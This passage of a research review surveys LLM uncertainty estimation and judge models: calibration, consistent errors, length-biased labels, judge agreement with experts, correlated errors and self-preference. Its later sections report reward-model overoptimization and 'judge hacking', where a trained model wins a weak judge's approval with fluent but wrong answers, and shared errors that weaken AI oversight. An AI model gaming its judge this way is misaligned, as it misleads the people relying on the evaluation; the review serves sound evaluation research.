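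Results for newer models are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as question-answering agents. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was in that range for almost all its answers, so accepting only answers above 90% would have rejected almost none of them. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores were more spread out.

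A model's internal states may contain a more realistic estimate than the probability it states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that an 8-billion-parameter model rated 93% likely came true 70% of the time, and those it rated 75% likely came true 44% of the time. A small classifier that used the model's internal states cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. However, it ranked the forecasts no better than the stated probabilities did, so it improved calibration but didn't help identify which forecasts were wrong.

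### Errors that come back every time

Sampling, like repeated runs with dropout, can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their method to what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

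*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines consistent errors. In its tests, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. Four types of detection method all performed poorly on consistent errors.

Repeated sampling may miss a growing share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors that vary between samples and 50 that stay the same, while a larger model makes 50 of each. The larger model makes 60% fewer errors, but the share that repeated sampling can't reveal rises from 20% to 50%.

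In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, many of them about images. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which need the same skill but may differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure was the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

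Small lapses lower this measure sharply. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the chance that all four answers are right is 33%. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure.

On average, about half of a model's shortfall came from questions it failed in all six runs. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one right answer in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. So when it made any mistake in four tries, it was wrong all four times in about 84% of cases (2.1 ÷ 2.5). For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this figure was about 35%. These figures fit the pattern in *Too Consistent to Detect*, although a model that fails four times may give four different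 wrong answers, and sampling would reveal those differences.

Testing close variants of a question exposed failures that a single version would have missed. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had it in only one of their four variants. A developer who had tested only the other three would have thought the model reliable.

Comparing different models may help detect consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that these errors often differ between models, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal states improved detection. But some questions are hard for almost every model. In one of Kelly and colleagues' question families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

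Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one earlier model had failed, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests. Mistakes in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

### Length affects both the score and the label

To test uncertainty methods, researchers need to label each answer right or wrong, and they have often done this by measuring its overlap with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a bad method look good.

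Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". A model answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal." One of its seven words matches the reference, so its precision is 1/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.25. Many studies count an answer as correct only if its F1 is at least 0.5, so they would count this correct answer as wrong.

The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, as it does for translations. If every word has a probability of 0.95, the one-word answer "Portugal" has a probability of 0.95 and the seven-word answer has 0.70. The method therefore wrongly rates the longer answer as more doubtful, and the label wrongly marks it as incorrect, also because of its length. The test counts these two errors as a successful detection.

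Labelling errors that depend on answer length favour uncertainty methods that also depend on length, whereas random errors, like noise in translation ratings, don't favour any method. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of labelling answers, and the ranking changed with the labels. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive under several overlap measures but came last when language models labelled the answers.

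Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust. Labels from language models, including AlignScore, agreed best with these judgments, which supports Vashurin and colleagues' decision to use AlignScore in much of LM-Polygraph. But a language model can share other biases with an uncertainty method, especially if the same model both labels the answers and estimates the uncertainty. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's labels against human labels for each new task.

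### Questions with many good answers

Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty, but harmless differences in content still count. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the program put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and wrongly treated the answer as doubtful.

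The problem is worse when a question has no single answer. If someone asks for a name for a bakery, ten samples may contain ten good suggestions, with a semantic entropy of 2.30. Ten different invented birthplaces for the same person would have the same entropy. A 2025 study by Yang and others, cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, found that uncertainty estimates can get worse on questions with several valid answers.

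Most of the evidence avoids this difficulty. Santilli and colleagues chose questions with a single answer because correctness is easier to define, *ConfidenceBench* is multiple-choice, and Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to answers they could grade objectively. The biographies are more open-ended, since they can include different facts, but each claim is still either true or false. These studies therefore test whether a signal can detect factual mistakes, not poor advice or weak arguments. The human ratings that Ren and colleagues collected come closer to testing quality beyond factual accuracy, because an article can have many good summaries.

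## Judge models that score open-ended answers without references

A model's own uncertainty can't reveal errors it makes consistently, so developers often use a separate judge model to score its answers. The judge has the same role as a translation quality estimator. An estimator can check a translation against the source text, which contains the intended meaning, but a judge of open-ended answers may have only a question, such as how to get a rental deposit back.

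### What takes the place of a source text

Reward models are the closest relatives of trained estimators like CometKiwi. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train a language model to predict their choices. The model gives each answer a score, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

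If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that percentage, so the scores can rank answers but don't show whether any of them is good enough to use. Instead of a source text, a reward model relies on the preferences it learned from, including any preference people had for confident or well-presented answers.

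Prompted judges don't need this training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats, in which a judge scores one answer, chooses between two, or rates an answer against a reference. Without a reference, the judge has only the question and its own knowledge. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, with instructions to consider accuracy, depth and creativity and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Length and order may still affect the judgment despite this instruction.

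A rubric-based judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. Suppose a rubric for the deposit question gives 5 points for stating the legal deadline and 3 for advising a written request, and deducts 4 for citing a law that doesn't exist. An answer that states the deadline, doesn't advise a written request and cites an invented law scores 1 out of 8. Like MQM, this method replaces one broad judgement with several smaller ones, each with a fixed weight. The rubric supplies some of the information that a source text provides in translation, but only what its writer thought to include.

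Some open-ended answers do have a source, such as the documents a chatbot searched. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot answered that its documents didn't contain the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the same judge caught the error when it also saw the documents.

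Three judges were tested on a larger collection. Each judge's score was the average of the share of flawed items it flagged and the share of error-free items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Their scores differed by only about 0.02 in each condition, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A company that already has the relevant documents would gain more from showing them to a cheap judge than from buying a better one.

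### Agreement with experts

Experts are the obvious standard for testing judges, but they are expensive. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an annotator needed tens of hours to grade one investment report. Researchers therefore compare judges with experts on a sample, and some also measure how well the experts agree with one another. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

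kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of yes-or-no decisions and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60.

The table below includes kappa for rubric decisions about professional advice from *PRBench* (2025) and about financial reports from *FinResearchBench II* (2026). It also covers two other papers. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. In an experiment from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers chose between pairs of literature reviews.

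| Study | What the raters judged | Measure | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Professional advice | Kappa | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) | 0.589 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Financial reports | Kappa | 0.694 (three judges) | 0.622 |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.57 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Usefulness of literature reviews | Share of matching choices | 0.606 (Qwen3 235B) | 0.861 |

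On advice, financial reports and research ideas, the judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but a judge could still do better. If the experts' disagreements are random noise, a correlation of 0.57 between two experts means a perfect judge would have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with either of them. The experts and judges in *InsightPro* also agreed least on whether an idea was sound, which matters a great deal to anyone planning to work on it.

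The literature reviews are the clear exception. The judge had to pick a winner and got half a point whenever the experts didn't pick one, which limits its score, but this doesn't explain the most striking disagreement, which is that the judge badly underrated human writing. Experts ranked the drafts written by people first, while the judge ranked them eighth of ten and put GPT-5.2 first. The judge could still compare AI systems with one another. Its published ratings put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts' ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

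Zhao and colleagues then gave the judge examples of earlier expert votes, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts. Its agreement with experts improved, most of all on the quality of research suggestions. Some of that gain may come from showing the judge what human drafts look like.

The design of a validation study can also make a judge look better than it is. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and marked 97.5% as reasonable. But people may accept a plausible explanation for a score they wouldn't have given themselves. The studies in the table are more convincing because they compare separate judgements.

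### The same judge with and without a reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much judge models depend on having a correct answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Experts marked answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Every judge agreed more closely with the experts when it had a human-written reference. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly.

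Qwen 2.5 7B could judge answers better with a human reference than the much larger GPT-4o could without one. Some reward models were no better at choosing the correct answer than simple measures of word overlap with the reference. This suggests that training a model to predict preferences does not prepare it well to check answers to finance questions.

A reference written by a model needs checking like any other answer. GPT-4 had written the original references for the 40 added questions, and Krumdick and colleagues had to correct 15 of them before the experiment because they were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

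A test on research about perovskite solar cells gave similar results with a newer set of judges. According to *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and estimated accuracy at 62.1%. Claude Opus did much better, with a kappa of 0.557, but it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't verify the statistics in them.

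Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple explanation. They model a judge as working out its own answer and accepting any answer that matches it. Let c be the chance that the judge would answer correctly, and s the share of wrong answers that match the judge's own mistakes. The chance that the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one is then:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − s)

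If c is 0.7 and s is 0.1, the AUC is 0.80. If c is 0.3 and s is 0.25, it is 0.525, barely better than guessing. In the experiments, judges discriminated at chance level on research mathematics, where they could solve few problems. They did better on factual questions and graduate-level science.

The formula applies only to questions with one answer and no outside evidence. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, for example when a wrong unit reveals a mistake in a calculation. Nobody has shown that a judge must be able to write a good literature review to recognise one.

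References are also less useful when many answers are acceptable. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a reference raised a small judge's accuracy to 88% on questions with a single correct answer. On a test of following precise instructions, the same judge scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a correct reference summary along with the news article removed 82% of the precision that the judge had gained from the article. The reference may have led the judge to treat harmless differences in content as errors, much as a reference-based metric penalises a good translation that is worded differently.

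Studies differ on whether judges follow a wrong reference. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), judges checked the values that AI agents passed to software tools. On two of the three tests, when the correct value in the reference was replaced with a wrong one, judges accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often ignored a reference that conflicted with what they knew. The tasks may explain the difference, because a judge has no prior knowledge of a particular user's booking number but may be confident about a well-known fact.

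### Shared errors and self-preference

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks such as maths and code, where the correct result is known, and found that this was mostly why stronger models preferred their own answers. The same may not be true for essays or advice, where quality is harder to establish.

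Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully remove the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

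Their measure of similarity, CAPA, has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) ÷ (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, and CAPA removes this effect. Its full version also uses the probabilities models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

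*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even those from different companies.

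This weakens a second opinion. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and that a judge that would also get 700 right accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own.

If the judge's errors are independent of the model's, the judge is wrong on 90 of the 300 questions that the model misses, and picks the same wrong option as the model on 30 of them. If they pick the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, that number rises to 54. But models also tend to fail on the same hard questions. If the judge is wrong on 200 of the 300, it accepts 120 wrong answers at that 60% rate, even though its overall accuracy is still 70%.

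| Relation between the errors | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 490 | 30 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Often the same wrong option | 490 | 54 | 9.9% | 0.05 |
| Often the same wrong option and the same hard questions | 600 | 120 | 16.7% | 0.42 |

Without a judge, 30% of the answers would be wrong. The judge always helps, but in the last case the accepted answers contain about three times as many errors as you would expect if the two models' errors were independent. Two models are less likely to make exactly the same mistake in free text, but a judge may accept a persuasive wrong answer that it would never have produced itself.

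Judge models can share preferences as well as errors. In the experiment with literature reviews, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same choice about overall usefulness 74.7% of the time, more often than Qwen3 agreed with the experts. Zhao and colleagues think both models favoured fluent, well-formatted text over sound claims and good organisation. A developer who checked one judge against the other could have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

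Human labels can correct a judge's bias, but developers may still need many of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. This limit is serious for companies testing their newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

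### Optimising against a judge

Developers also use reward models and judges to train other models, which can exploit the judge's mistakes just as translation systems exploit an estimator's. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao and others needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used one "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against these other reward models, either by picking the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

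The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as optimisation continued. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score is 1.0 when d is 1, peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and drops to 0.8 when d is 10. The gold score is correct by definition, so the experiment measures only the errors of the reward models that imitate it. It leaves out the differences between the gold model's scores and real people's judgments, so it may understate the problem.

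*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 in place of the gold model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers was not the only cause.

In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model in training had to work out a town's population, which was 12,000. It calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 instead of 5,500, left out a doubling and answered 1,550. A weak judge accepted the answer, which was short, fluent and in the expected format. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model that trains on its own verdicts has this problem too, because those verdicts don't reliably track correctness.

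Bad feedback can do harm even when no model is trained on it. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after comments from a judge that couldn't see the user's instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any feedback, the share rose to 87%, and with an accurate list of the unmet requirements it reached 90%. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did nearly as much damage.

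### Translation's lessons for other evaluations

Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, argue that researchers who evaluate multilingual language models face problems that translation researchers have already worked on for decades. They make five recommendations:

- Write test questions in the language being tested instead of translating them.
- Check whether differences in scores are statistically significant and large enough to matter.
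- Report results for each language and task as well as averages.
- Examine the outputs to find patterns in the errors.
- Publish the prompts, code, outputs and scores.

They also want researchers to test the judges themselves, as WMT has done with translation metrics since 2007.

Their own experiments support several of these points. With GPT-4o as the judge, Aya Expanse 8B beat Qwen2.5 7B by 93 percentage points in Hebrew but lost by 21 in English. An average across languages would hide this difference. In Chinese, 300 questions were too few to show which model was better. Translating questions into another language and back increased Aya's average lead over Gemma 2 9B from 18 points to 32.

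Results from judge models also support reporting each quality separately. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed with experts about the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries much better than crowd workers did. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd workers had negative agreement with the experts, a failure that an overall score would have hidden.

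Significance tests are useful for small studies. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a judge matched 68% of individual expert choices between AI-written research reports, but with only ten pairs of reports, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. But significance tests can't detect a shared bias. More comparisons would only have made the literature-review judge's poor rating of the human drafts look more certain.

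Testing the judges is the most valuable of these proposals, but the result depends on whose opinions serve as the standard. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with the votes of people who had chatted with two models and picked a winner. Agreement was only 0.20 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the voters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two judge models agreed with experts about emotional-support answers at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72, while ordinary people reached only 0.41 to 0.53. Voters also find it increasingly hard to choose. Ties rose from 29% of the chat comparisons in 2023 to 40% in 2024.

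Translation researchers responded to a similar problem by having annotators mark specific errors. Rubrics apply the same idea to open-ended answers, but more detail doesn't always help. In *DEER* (2025), splitting a rubric for expert reports into many small items lowered the judges' correlation with experts. Adding guidance from specialists on what to look for in each report raised the correlation to the highest level in the study. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that three judges matched human-reviewed labels better when they made yes-or-no decisions than when they chose among three levels.

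Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation, so not every method will transfer. Legal essays are one example of this ambiguity. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three examiners and 26 judge models the same 15 Thai bar exam answers, along with the official answers and marking rules. All 29 raters gave similar scores on ten of the answers, but on the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Most of the models scored close to the majority, and none reproduced the minority reading. A developer who chose the judge with the highest average agreement would get one whose scores almost never reflected the dissenting examiner's objection, even if that examiner was right.
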